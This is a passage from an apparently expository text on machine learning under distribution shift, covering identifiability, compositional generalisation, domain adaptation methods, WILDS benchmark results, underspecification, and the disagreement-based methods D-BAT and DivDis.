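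### Assumptions that make the factors recoverable

Independent component analysis (ICA) can recover the factors by assuming that they are not normally distributed and that the data are a linear mixture of them. It can separate several recorded signals into their original sources. Suppose two factors are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so that they fill a square when plotted against each other. The rotation that produced u and v turns the square into a diamond, and we can work out the rotation from the diamond's orientation. With normal factors, the plot is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle, so we cannot work out the rotation from it.

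This is not enough if the mixing can be non-linear. Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner (2018), in *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning*, add an observed auxiliary variable t, such as the time at which a camera took each picture. The factors must be independent at any given value of t:

p(s | t) = p(s₁ | t) · p(s₂ | t) · …

The factors' distributions must also vary enough with t. In the rotation example, suppose the variance of s₁ rises from 1 in the morning to 4 in the afternoon, while that of s₂ stays at 1. In the morning, u and v are independent, just like the true factors. In the afternoon, they have a covariance of (4 − 1)/2 = 1.5, so they can't be the true factors. The method uses such changes by training a network to distinguish inputs paired with their true auxiliary values from inputs paired with shuffled ones.

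Other results avoid auxiliary variables. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), for example, restricts the mixing process instead. All of these assumptions concern how the data arose, and a developer needs some reason to believe them. Even when they hold, the method recovers factors without naming them, so someone still has to find out which feature represents shape and whether the labels refer to shape.

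*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) reports that existing large pre-trained models have nearly identifiable representations, and that ICA can in practice resolve the remaining linear ambiguity. But reaching the same representation in every training run does not ensure that its features match real factors, and the paper proves that they do only under a further assumption about the data. A match is also hard to check. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) shows that the standard measures can wrongly indicate success or failure when their assumptions do not hold.

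The cow and camel data violate the most basic assumption, because shape and background are not independent. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves that if the true factors are correlated, as foot length and height are, a model that assumes independent factors can match the data perfectly only if its representation is entangled. For the cows and camels, a model that generated animal and background independently would put half its probability on cows on sand and camels on grass, which never occur in training. A model with a single factor, for cow on grass or camel on sand, would give every real picture twice the probability. Träuble and colleagues found the same problem in experiments with 4,260 models, and could correct it after training by using a small number of labels.

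### New combinations of familiar factors

A disentangled representation should help most when familiar factors appear in new combinations. Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, using 17 approaches and more than 2,000 models. In one kind of test, a model trained on small hearts and large squares might have to judge the size of a large heart. Other tests used factor values between or beyond those in training. The disentanglement methods learned their features without the factor labels, though three of the four used pairs of related images. A small network then used labels to learn to read the factors from those features.

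Every approach failed at least some of the tests, and the disentanglement methods did no better than ordinary supervised networks. When a factor went beyond its training range, models tended to predict a value closer to the training average, so they underestimated the size of large objects. However, if only one factor was outside its range, the models usually still predicted the others accurately.

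More disentangled representations were associated with better predictions (a correlation of 0.63). Schott and colleagues also tried an artificial representation that was perfectly disentangled on both the training and test images. The readout network then predicted almost perfectly, with an R² of at least 0.99. This suggests that the main problem was in the learned features, which no longer tracked the factors properly on unfamiliar images, rather than in the readout. The theorems that guarantee recovery of the factors apply only to the training distribution, so they do not rule out this failure.

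These results are more troubling because the test of new combinations was fairly easy. It held out one corner of the range of combinations. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) calls such tests shallow because a test image may differ from a training image in only one relevant factor.

Perfectly separated factors are not always enough for a network to generalise to new combinations either. In *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025) gave networks the exact horizontal and vertical coordinates of a spot and trained them to draw it. The training data covered every value of each coordinate but left out spots in the middle of the image. When asked for a spot there, the networks drew several, apparently by overlaying training images that shared one of the two coordinates. Their later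 layers had mixed the coordinates again.

Perfect separation was enough for Schott and colleagues' readout but not for these networks, perhaps because generating an image from factors is a different task from inferring factors from an image. Liang and colleagues got good results on the missing region by changing the architecture or the training data so that the network had to draw each coordinate separately in the image. This solution requires knowing which factors matter and how they combine. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) describes interacting factors as the hard case, in which models can separate the factors well and still fail on new combinations.

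*Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) reports that a model could rebuild handwritten digits with combinations of features it had not seen in training, such as a thick 7. This shows that the representation kept the information needed to rebuild the image, but a classifier would still have to learn how to use it.

### Corrupted photographs and very large training sets

Self-supervised methods have more to learn from large collections of ordinary photographs than from simple shapes. In *Can Self-Supervised Representation Learning Methods Withstand Distribution Shifts and Corruptions?*, Chhipa, Holmgren and colleagues (2023) tested six networks that had learned from ImageNet without labels. They froze the representations, trained heads on labelled ImageNet photographs and tested them on ImageNet photographs corrupted in 19 ways, each at five levels of severity.

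The networks' error scores, measured relative to a baseline and averaged over the corruptions, ranged from 70.5 to 76.0, compared with 76.7 for a supervised network. At the highest severity, all six had similarly high error rates. The averages also hide large differences between corruptions:

| Corruption | Self-supervised networks | Supervised network |
|---|---|---|
| Changed brightness | 41 to 50 | 57 |
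| Changed saturation | 44 to 50 | 58 |
| Fog | 79 to 90 | 66 |

Lower scores are better. Self-supervised methods usually train on randomly recoloured pictures, so their good results on brightness and saturation may partly come from training on similar changes. They were not trained with added fog. Recolouring cannot explain every difference, because the self-supervised networks also did better on compressed images, but it makes a general ability hard to distinguish from familiarity with the test conditions.

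The same question arises at a larger scale with models trained on images from the web. These models often do well on sketches, paintings and unusual photographs that classifiers trained only on ImageNet tend to get wrong. One explanation is that broad training produces features that extrapolate to new kinds of picture. The other is that the training collection already contains sketches and paintings, so the test is OOD relative to ImageNet but not relative to the model's own training data. If one image in 10,000 is a sketch, a collection of 400 million contains 40,000 sketches, and success on sketches after training on that many would not normally count as extrapolation.

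To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could remove the sketches from the training data, retrain the model and test it on sketches again. Training a second model with the same number of random images removed would show how much of any loss came from having less data. The result would also depend on what counts as a sketch. Deleting near copies of the test images rules out memorisation, but it leaves thousands of other sketches from which the model can learn the style. Testing whether the model can extrapolate to a new style requires removing all images in that style.

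Results from smaller pre-trained models give some reason for caution. The networks Schott and colleagues tested included some pre-trained on ImageNet or the larger ImageNet-21K, which they trained further on photographs of objects attached to a robotic finger. Pre-training improved the results on average, but accuracy still fell sharply on new combinations and values. The networks date from 2021, so these results do not show what the largest current models can do.

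CLIP, a model from OpenAI, learns to match images with their captions. People wrote the captions for other purposes, but the text still acts as a form of label. A caption such as "a cow on the beach" names both the animal and the background, information that the original cow and camel data lacked. CLIP can also classify a picture by comparing it with descriptions of the possible classes, so the captions help to provide the head as well as the features. CLIP's robustness is therefore weak evidence for what a model could learn from images alone.

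DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learn image features without captions, so they come closer to testing whether features learned without labels carry over to new conditions. But good results from either model don't show that the test conditions were absent from its training data, because a web collection can contain those conditions with or without captions.

For many users, it is enough that the training data covered their kind of image. A developer who wants to classify sketches has little reason to care whether the model extrapolated to them or was trained on thousands of them. The difference matters to the hospital with the new scanner, because a training set collected before the scanner existed contains none of its images.

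## Adapting to a new distribution with its unlabelled inputs

Once the hospital starts using its new scanner, it collects unlabelled patches every day, and a developer can train on them along with the labelled patches from the old scanners. The two-worlds argument still applies, so the developer needs an assumption that links the new patches to the right labels. Adaptation methods differ mainly in which assumption they make, and each fails when its assumption is false.

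### Hiding which scanner produced a patch

The error bound suggests looking for a representation in which source and target inputs are hard to tell apart. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, made this part of a network's training. A feature extractor turns each input into a representation. A label predictor uses the representation to name the class, and a domain classifier uses it to guess whether the input came from the source or the target. Half of each training batch consists of labelled source inputs and half of unlabelled target inputs. The feature extractor minimises:

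label loss on source inputs − λ × domain loss on all inputs

Because of the minus sign, training adjusts the feature extractor to increase the domain classifier's loss, and the domain classifier to reduce it. Ganin and colleagues do this with a layer between the two that passes the features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. If stain colour reveals the scanner, for example, the reversed gradient weakens the features that record colour, unless they are needed to predict the label. The weight λ starts at 0 and rises towards 1, because the domain classifier's signal is noisy at first.

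The method worked well on several pairs of image collections:

| Labelled source | Unlabelled target | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial training | Training with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | The same digits blended with photographs | 52.3% | 76.7% | 96.0% |
| Computer-generated numbers | House numbers | 86.7% | 91.1% | 92.2% |
| House numbers | Handwritten digits | 54.9% | 73.9% | 99.4% |
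| Computer-generated road signs | Real road signs | 79.0% | 88.7% | 99.8% |

Ganin and colleagues' adaptation method worked from house numbers to handwritten digits but failed in the other direction, where accuracy stayed at about 25% with or without adaptation. They noticed that a network trained on handwritten digits separated the two collections more strongly than one trained on house numbers, and they think this probably explains the difference.

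Nothing in this loss stops the network from matching each target class with the wrong source class, as in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample.

The developer also has to choose λ and the other settings without target labels. Ganin and colleagues used reverse validation for this in their smaller experiments. The developer adapts a classifier from source to target and uses it to label the target inputs. The developer then adapts a second classifier from those labelled inputs back to the source and checks its predictions against the true source labels. This catches settings that scramble the classes at random. But if the first classifier swaps tumour and normal and the second swaps them back, the check gives a perfect score even though every target prediction is wrong.

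Ganin and colleagues' tests on product reviews suggest that hiding the domain is not the only way to adapt. The task was to predict whether a review was favourable, with training reviews from one kind of product and test reviews from another. Averaged over twelve pairs of products, an ordinary network was right 76.1% of the time and the domain-adversarial network 76.3%. Using features from an autoencoder trained on unlabelled reviews of both products raised the ordinary network's accuracy to 80.3%, and using them in the domain-adversarial network gave 81.3%. The features helped even though they made the products easier to tell apart than the raw text did. This does not strictly contradict the theory, which gives only an upper limit on the error, although Ganin and colleagues remark that it seems to.

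### Training on the model's own answers

Self-training uses the model's answers on target inputs as if they were labels. The developer trains a model on the source, runs it on the target, keeps the answers in which the model is most confident, and trains on those.

Suppose a model classifies tissue by darkness alone. At the old hospitals, normal patches have darkness between 1 and 2 and tumours between 3 and 4, so the model puts its threshold at 2.5. The new scanner makes everything darker by 0.8. Normal patches now lie between 1.8 and 2.8, and the model mislabels those above 2.5 as tumours. These errors make up 15% of all patches if the two classes are equally common. The developer keeps only the patches more than 0.5 from the threshold, which are the normal patches below 2.0 and all of the tumours, which now start at 3.8. The model has labelled all of these correctly. Retraining on them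 alone moves the threshold to 2.9, the middle of the gap, and the model makes no more errors.

If the scanner makes everything darker by 2, the same procedure fails. Normal patches then lie between 3 and 4, so the model classifies every patch as a tumour with high confidence. All of the patches pass the confidence filter, and retraining on them reinforces the mistake. With images from intermediate stages, darker by 0.8 and then by 1.6, the developer could have moved the threshold in steps.

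*Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) lists the assumptions behind existing proofs that self-training works. One proof assumes that the shift is gradual. Another assumes that the source model is already reasonably accurate on the target and that the target inputs satisfy a condition called expansion. A third requires the source and target to overlap substantially after the images are randomly altered during training. The second scanner does not meet the assumptions of any of these proofs.

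Most versions also keep the labelled source data in training. Pseudo-Label, one of the simplest, updates the model's answers at every training step and gradually increases their weight, since most of them are wrong at first. FixMatch takes the model's answer for a lightly altered picture and trains the model to give the same answer for a heavily altered version. Noisy Student fully trains a teacher model, then uses its answers to train a student, which becomes the next teacher.

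### Clocks and butterflies

In contrastive pre-training, the developer first trains a representation on unlabelled inputs from both domains by matching altered versions of each picture, then trains a classifier on the labelled source inputs. Neither step hides which domain an input came from.

To explain why it can work, Shen and colleagues use an example with four kinds of picture: drawn clocks, drawn butterflies, photographed clocks and photographed butterflies. Only the drawings have labels, and the goal is to classify the photographs. The alterations can blur the differences between the kinds. A crop that keeps 8% of a picture may not show whether the picture is of a clock or a butterfly, and removing the colour makes a photograph look more like a drawing.

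The strength of the link between two kinds is how often the altered versions of one original look like those two kinds. Suppose the relative strengths are:

- 0.50 if class and domain are both the same
- 0.22 if only the domain differs
- 0.18 if only the class differs
- 0.10 if both differ

These strengths arise if an alteration leaves an input's apparent class and domain both unchanged about 68% of the time, changes only the domain 15% of the time, only the class 12% and both 5%.

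Four independent patterns of +1 and −1 describe everything a feature could record about the four kinds:

| Kind of picture | Constant | Class | Domain | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn clock | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Drawn butterfly | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Photographed clock | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Photographed butterfly | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Eigenvalue | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Eigenvalue after swapping 0.22 and 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

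The eigenvalue of a pattern measures how well the alterations preserve the pattern, and equals the stability in Luthra and colleagues' theory. We can calculate the eigenvalue by starting from a drawn clock and adding up the pattern's values, weighted by the links. For the class pattern this gives 0.50 + 0.22 − 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.44.

Pre-training keeps the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. If the representation can hold three, it keeps the constant, class and domain patterns and drops the interaction. A classifier trained on the drawings can't use the constant or domain patterns, which are the same for both kinds of drawing, so it uses the class pattern and classifies every photograph correctly. The domain pattern also separates photographs from drawings perfectly, so here a representation learned without labels supports both perfect detection and perfect generalisation.

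Swapping 0.22 and 0.10 gives a photographed clock a stronger link to a drawn butterfly than to a drawn clock. The class pattern then has the smallest eigenvalue, so it drops out. The classifier has to use the interaction pattern, which matches the class pattern on drawings but reverses it on photographs. It therefore gets every drawing right and every photograph wrong, so no test on drawings would reveal the problem.

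Swapping the two numbers has the same effect as exchanging the names of the two kinds of photograph. A program given only the links and the labelled drawings could not tell the two cases apart, so the two-worlds argument applies again. Pre-training pairs each photograph with the drawing it is more strongly linked to, and the alterations determine which drawing that is. A developer who removes colour at random supplies the knowledge that colour doesn't distinguish clocks from butterflies. With tissue patches, the links may well pair the wrong classes if normal tissue from the new scanner has the same colour as tumours from the old one and the alterations don't change colour.

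In this example, transfer still works without the limit of three features. With all four patterns available, a classifier that keeps its weights as small as possible would give a drawn clock a score of 0.44 + 0.20 = 0.64 and a photographed clock 0.44 − 0.20 = 0.24. The second score is lower but still positive, so the answer is right. The sign of that score depends only on whether 0.22 is larger than 0.10. Shen and colleagues report that later work proved transfer in a more general setting using only a condition of this kind.

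Shen and colleagues' own theorem covers any number of classes, with many pictures for each combination of class and domain. It requires links to be strongest between pictures that share both class and domain, and weakest between pictures that share neither. The error on the target then falls as the number of pictures grows, and falls faster when these link strengths differ more. The theorem assumes that the chance of a link between two pictures depends only on their classes and domains, a setup Shen and colleagues call highly stylised.

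### Domains that remain easy to tell apart

Real representations behave much like those in the example. Shen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell apart two domains showing the same class of object in DomainNet, a collection of drawings, photographs and other kinds of image. The error was 8% with features from the contrastive method SwAV and 14% with domain-adversarial features. Guessing would give an error of 50%, so adversarial training had not come close to hiding the domain.

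Contrastive pre-training was nevertheless about as accurate as the best adaptation methods, or better. The table gives accuracy on the target, where "strong alterations" are the heavy crops and colour changes used in contrastive training:

| Test | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, strong alterations | Domain-adversarial, strong alterations | Contrastive pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet, average of 12 pairs | 26.7% | 37.7% | 45.8% | 44.9% |
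| Living-17, new kinds of animal in familiar classes | 60.2% | 63.3% | 71.3% | 75.1% |
| Entity-30, new kinds of object in familiar classes | 52.7% | 52.5% | 57.5% | 62.0% |
| STL-10 to CIFAR-10, two sets of small photographs | 44.8% | 57.4% | 55.2% | 75.4% |

On DomainNet, the strong alterations alone improved ordinary training by 11 points, and contrastive pre-training on the unlabelled pictures added another 7. Most of this improvement came from the knowledge built into the alterations, which required no target pictures. On Living-17, the alterations added only 3 points and the pre-training added 12.

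Shen and colleagues also tested whether the links predict accuracy. They estimated each link from how often a classifier confused two kinds of picture, then fitted a formula based on two ratios, the domain-only link and the class-only link, each divided by the link where both differ. For contrastive learning, the fit had an R² of 0.78 across the twelve pairs of domains. The average was only 0.21 for ordinary training and the rival adaptation methods, so the links seem to capture something specific to contrastive learning. But twelve pairs are few for a formula with two fitted exponents. Estimating the links also requires target labels, so a developer could not use the formula to decide whether to trust an adapted model.

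Shen and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an intervention. They trained a classifier to recognise which domain each Living-17 picture came from, then pre-trained only on the pictures it recognised most confidently. Accuracy on the target was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size. The pictures easiest to recognise as source or target apparently contribute least to linking the two domains.

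In SwAV's features, the direction that separates classes was nearly at a right angle to the direction that separates domains, with an average cosine below 0.02. This is weak evidence that the features represent class and domain separately, because two random directions in 2,000 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Between the source and the target, the directions that separate classes had cosines of 0.40 on Living-17 and 0.19 on DomainNet, far above chance, so the two domains partly share the features that identify a class.

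### Adapting a model already in use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to the inputs it receives. It suits a hospital that buys a model but has no access to its training data.

One common technique recalculates, from the new inputs, the averages that a network uses to standardise its features. Suppose tumour and normal patches are equally common, and a feature averages 1 for tumours and −1 for normal patches, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each class. A model that calls a patch a tumour if the value is positive has an error rate of 2.3%. A new scanner adds 3 to every value, so the model calls nearly everything a tumour and its error rate rises to about 50%. Subtracting the average of the new patches, which is 3, restores the original error rate.

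Subtracting the average works only if the mix of classes stays the same. If 90% of the new patches are tumours, the average of all the new patches is 3.8. After subtraction, the tumours average only 0.2, and about a third of them fall below zero. The model then misclassifies 31% of all the patches, most of them tumours that it labels normal. A small batch from a single patient could easily have such a mix.

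Another technique adjusts the model's weights to make its predictions on the new inputs more confident. Like self-training, it assumes that the initial predictions are mostly right. It can also produce a useless model, since labelling every patch normal with complete certainty maximises confidence.

Some recent methods leave most or all of the trained network unchanged. *Learning to Adapt Frozen CLIP for Few-Shot Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2025) keeps CLIP's weights fixed and adapts to each new domain using a small sample of inputs from that domain. Compared with an earlier method of the same kind, it improved scores on wildlife-camera photographs by 2.1 points with a larger version of CLIP and 5.1 points with a smaller one. On satellite images, the gains were 0.3 and 3.1 points. CLIP's accuracy on such images was low before adaptation, so its broad training had not made adaptation unnecessary.

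*Chaos Is a LADDER* (2026) describes a method that summarises the style of the unlabelled target inputs and uses the summary to weight each source domain's contribution to the answer. For wildlife photographs, it makes one summary for each new camera and compares it with 64 source cameras. The model is trained only on source data, so a bad batch of target inputs cannot permanently damage it. The method still assumes that cameras whose pictures look alike need similar classification rules.

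### Eight tests with realistic shifts

Most of the successes above involve digits, drawings or familiar photographs. Sagawa and colleagues tested whether adaptation methods work on the shifts that developers face in practice. Their benchmark, WILDS 2.0, adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight WILDS datasets. In more than 600 experiments, most methods did no better than ordinary supervised training, which ignores the unlabelled data.

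The table gives results on shifted data. Higher is better in every row, and a dash means that Sagawa and colleagues did not run the method:

| Task and measure | Ordinary training | Domain-adversarial | Pseudo-Label | Noisy Student | Self-supervised pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours at a new hospital (accuracy, %) | 82.0 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Land use in later satellite images (worst region's accuracy, %) | 34.8 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
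| Animals at new cameras (F1 score averaged over species) | 32.2 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Wealth in new countries (correlation) | 0.49 | 0.33 | – | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Wheat heads in new fields (accuracy, %) | 50.5 | – | 42.7 | 49.3 | – |
| Activity of new molecules (average precision, %) | 28.3 | 20.4 | 19.7 | 27.5 | – |
| Toxic comments (worst group's accuracy, %) | 66.6 | – | 66.9 | – | 65.7 |
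| Star ratings by new reviewers (10th-percentile accuracy, %) | 54.2 | 53.3 | 52.3 | – | 53.9 |

The only clear gains are in the first two rows. SwAV raised accuracy at the new hospital from 82.0% to 91.4% and cut the standard deviation between training runs from 7.4 points to 2.0. The small gain on toxic comments is well within the variation between runs.

Domain-adversarial training reduced accuracy on some tasks. Accuracy fell by nearly 14 points at the new hospital and from 90.6% to 86.9% at the familiar hospitals. Sagawa and colleagues note that newer methods of this family might do better, as might versions that treat each hospital or camera as a separate domain instead of pooling them.

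Sagawa and colleagues also trained with the true labels of the "unlabelled" target satellite images to find out how much there was to gain. Ordinary training with those labels reached 58.7% in the worst region, so Noisy Student had recovered 3 of a possible 24 points. The same test on animal pictures gave a score of 44.0, compared with 32.2 for ordinary training without the extra labels, and no adaptation method recovered any of that difference. This may be partly because the unlabelled animal pictures didn't come from the target cameras.

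The successful methods relied heavily on alterations that leave the label unchanged. Developers know many of these for photographs but few for text or molecules, and the text and molecule experiments used none. This fits Shen and colleagues' theory, in which the alterations link source and target. The use of alterations doesn't explain every result, since SwAV also used them on the wealth and animal tasks and did worse than ordinary training on both.

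To check whether faulty code explained the failures, Sagawa and colleagues ran the same methods on DomainNet, training on labelled photographs and adapting to sketches. All but one beat ordinary training, and FixMatch raised accuracy from 35.9% to 50.2%, so the failures were not simply due to faulty code. On WILDS, FixMatch scored below ordinary training on every task where they tried it, including the new hospital task, where its accuracy was 71.0%. The researchers suggest that constantly updating the model's own labels may hurt, since Noisy Student updates them much less often and did better.

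The two sets of results also differ in how much help the methods had from labels. For DomainNet, Sagawa and colleagues followed a common practice and chose the settings using labelled sketches, which they acknowledge overestimates performance. For WILDS, they used labelled data from domains other than the target, such as a fifth hospital. A developer with labels only from the source would have less labelled data for choosing settings, so even the WILDS figures may somewhat overstate the performance that developer could expect.

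### Better starting points and better alterations

Later work has improved the tumour results considerably, partly by starting from better features. *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* is a 2025 example.

That paper starts with a pre-trained network and applies contrastive learning across the source domains, without target inputs. Accuracy at the new hospital rose from 88.7% with ordinary training to 96.7%, which is higher than SwAV achieved in 2021 with unlabelled patches from that hospital. A developer can therefore do very well on this task without target patches, but we can't conclude from the comparison that the patches were useless, because the networks differ. On the task of recognising animals at new cameras, the same method raised the score only from 31.3 to 32.7.

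*Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) reports that the shift between hospitals persists even with representations from a strong pre-trained network such as DINOv2. In one run, the loss on held-out source patches kept falling until the eighth pass through the data, by which time the network had overfitted to features specific to the source hospitals. Using that loss to decide when to stop training would therefore have meant stopping too late. The paper proposes choosing between versions of the model by comparing their predictions on the target patches with those of a second network. This needs no target labels, but the accuracy of the second network's predictions limits how good the choice can be.

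*Connect Later* (2024) found that pre-training with generic alterations gives no consistent gain over supervised training on the source. It recommends adding alterations designed for the particular shift when training on the labelled data. For wildlife cameras, for example, a developer could cut out a labelled animal and paste it onto an empty photograph from a new camera. The developer can keep the original label because they know that changing the background doesn't change the species.

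## Choosing between rules that fit the training data equally well

A developer who pastes animals onto new backgrounds has already realised that the network might judge by the background. But often nobody has noticed that more than one rule fits the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on new data from the source distribution. This becomes a problem when those models behave differently on other data.

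A standard model of an epidemic has two unknowns, the rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease and the number of days D for which that person stays infectious. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, so early case counts reveal only this difference. The growth rate is 0.2 per day if β is 0.3 and D is 10, and also if β is 0.7 and D is 2. But the first pair predicts that 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts 4.5%. More case counts from the early weeks would not show which pair is right, but studying how long patients stay infectious would.

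### Identical training, different results

To look for the same problem in neural networks, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. They did the same with 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pre-trained on a much bigger collection, varying only the last stage of training. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets. ObjectNet contains familiar kinds of object in varied settings:

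| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| ImageNet, pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| ImageNet, changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ImageNet, changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ImageNet but differed much more on some of the corrupted pictures, and their ImageNet accuracy barely helped predict which would do well on those. However, a better seed would recover only a small part of the lost accuracy, since accuracy fell from 76% to 20% on pixelated pictures, far more than it varied between copies.

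Small differences between models can matter in medicine. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Performance varied more between copies on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). Calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, was similar for two of the copies on the four familiar camera types but clearly different on the new one.

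In an underspecified problem, a rule that generalises well is as accurate on the source data as one that generalises badly. This differs from cases in which a spurious feature really does improve source accuracy. For example, doctors draw ink marks around skin lesions they believe are cancerous, and their judgement may rest on information that the photograph lacks. The most accurate model on such photographs has to use the ink.

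### The simplest rule usually wins

Changing the seed reveals only the rules that training tends to find, and training is strongly biased towards simple ones. Researchers call this simplicity bias. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) note in *Agree to Disagree* that it is often credited with helping networks to generalise within the source distribution, because simple rules are less likely to overfit. But they also cite evidence that a network may use only the simplest feature available, even when complex features predict the label equally well or better.

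In one experiment, each handwritten digit had its own colour in training, so that all the 1s were pink, for instance, but the test digits had random colours. An ordinary network had evidently learned the colours, because it was right only 12.3% of the time, when guessing would score 10%.

The same thing can happen by accident. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes a collection of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain to treat it. A classifier trained on these images can learn to look for the drain and then do worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis.

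Simplicity bias is an assumption that the simpler rule is right, and it is sometimes a good one. Pagliardini and colleagues stress that complex features are not inherently better. But training favours the simpler rule without showing the developer the alternatives.

### Training models to disagree

Two methods published in 2022 use unlabelled target inputs to bring the alternatives into view. DivDis, the method in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, trains several heads on a shared representation. All of them must fit the source labels, but their answers on the target should be as unrelated as possible. The loss has three terms:

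Σᵢ source loss(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(fᵢ; fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

The second term is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on target inputs, which measures how much knowing one prediction reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose the four combinations of cow or camel with grass or sand are equally common in the target data. If both heads classify by background, their predictions always match and the mutual information is 1 bit. If one classifies by shape and the other by background, they agree on half the pictures and the mutual information is 0.

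Rewarding disagreement alone would not have the same effect, because a head that reversed every answer of the background head would disagree with it completely while using the same feature. The second term penalises such a head, which has 1 bit of mutual information with the background head. It would not penalise a head that called every target picture a cow, since that head would have no mutual information with any other. The third term is meant to prevent this by comparing each head's proportions of answers on the target with the proportions p(y) that the developer expects. These expected proportions are a further assumption, though Lee, Yao and Finn found that the results were not very sensitive to them.

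Pagliardini and colleagues' method, D-BAT, trains whole networks one after another. The first, h₁, learns in the ordinary way. The second, h₂, minimises its source loss plus α times a penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabelled inputs. With two classes, the penalty for each input is:

−log(p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities for each class. If both give "cow" a probability of 0.9, the penalty is −log 0.18, or 1.71. If the second gives it 0.1 instead, the penalty falls to 0.20. For a simplified problem in which colour and shape predict the label equally well, Pagliardini and colleagues prove that if the first network uses only colour, the second will use only shape. The proof requires unlabelled inputs in which colour and shape point to different labels, so a target containing only combinations of colour and shape seen in training would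 not help.

Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling source and target inputs apart is easier than using diverse features. The second network can then apply the first one's rule to source inputs and the opposite rule to target inputs, so it fits the source and disagrees on the target without learning a new feature. Inputs that are very easy to detect as OOD may therefore be poor ones for finding alternative rules.

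The table shows D-BAT's accuracy on the target. The last column shows what happened when the unlabelled pictures came from a third distribution instead:

| Task | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled target pictures | D-BAT, other unlabelled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 12.3% | 90.2% | 90.1% |
| Digit beside a coat or dress | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit beside a car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
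| Birds on water or land | 86.0% | 88.7% | – |
| Tumours at a new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

The 90.1% for coloured digits comes from an easier test with five digits, on which ordinary training scored 27.1%. The first three tasks have an exact tie in the source data, and D-BAT's gains on them are mostly large. On photographs of everyday objects, it made no clear difference to a single model's accuracy. The D-BAT figures are for the better of two networks, which the researchers chose by accuracy on validation data. If the validation pictures had the same tie as the training pictures, both networks would have scored well and the choice between them would have been arbitrary.

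### Picking a rule with a few labels

DivDis ranks the target inputs by how much the heads disagree. A person labels the top few, and DivDis keeps the head that gets the most right. Most of the experiments used two heads and 16 labels, although one label was enough for pictures that joined a digit to a car or truck.

An experiment on classifying birds shows that finding alternative rules and using labels to choose between them are both necessary. In the source data, every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land. The target data included the other combinations, and the score was accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using labels to choose the better network raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both networks relied on the background. DivDis scored 82.4%. Lee, Yao and Finn report that, in tests of this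 kind, DivDis with four target labels beat two methods that trained on 128.

DivDis is less impressive where the tie is only partial. On one such collection of celebrity photographs, it scored 55.0% for the worst group. A rival method scored 81.1% when its settings were tuned with group labels, and 40.6% when they were not. On tumours at a new hospital, DivDis scored 90.4%, better than the other methods in its comparison. The comparison left out self-supervised pre-training, with which Sagawa and colleagues obtained 91.4%.

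The number of labels needed to find the right rule depends on the number of candidates. A yes-or-no label has two possible values, so two labels can distinguish at most four rules and three at most eight. With eight candidates, three labels are enough if each labelled picture splits the remaining candidates in half, but it may take seven if each picture can rule out only one. Choosing pictures at random takes longer, because labelling a picture on which all the candidates agree rules none of them out. If they disagree on one picture in ten, a developer would have to label ten on average to find the first useful one.

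Choosing between candidate rules is the clearest way to get from detecting a difference to answering correctly. Unlabelled inputs show where the rules disagree, which can reduce the number of labels needed to a handful, but the final choice still requires a label. This approach also assumes that the right rule is among the candidates and that the labels are accurate.

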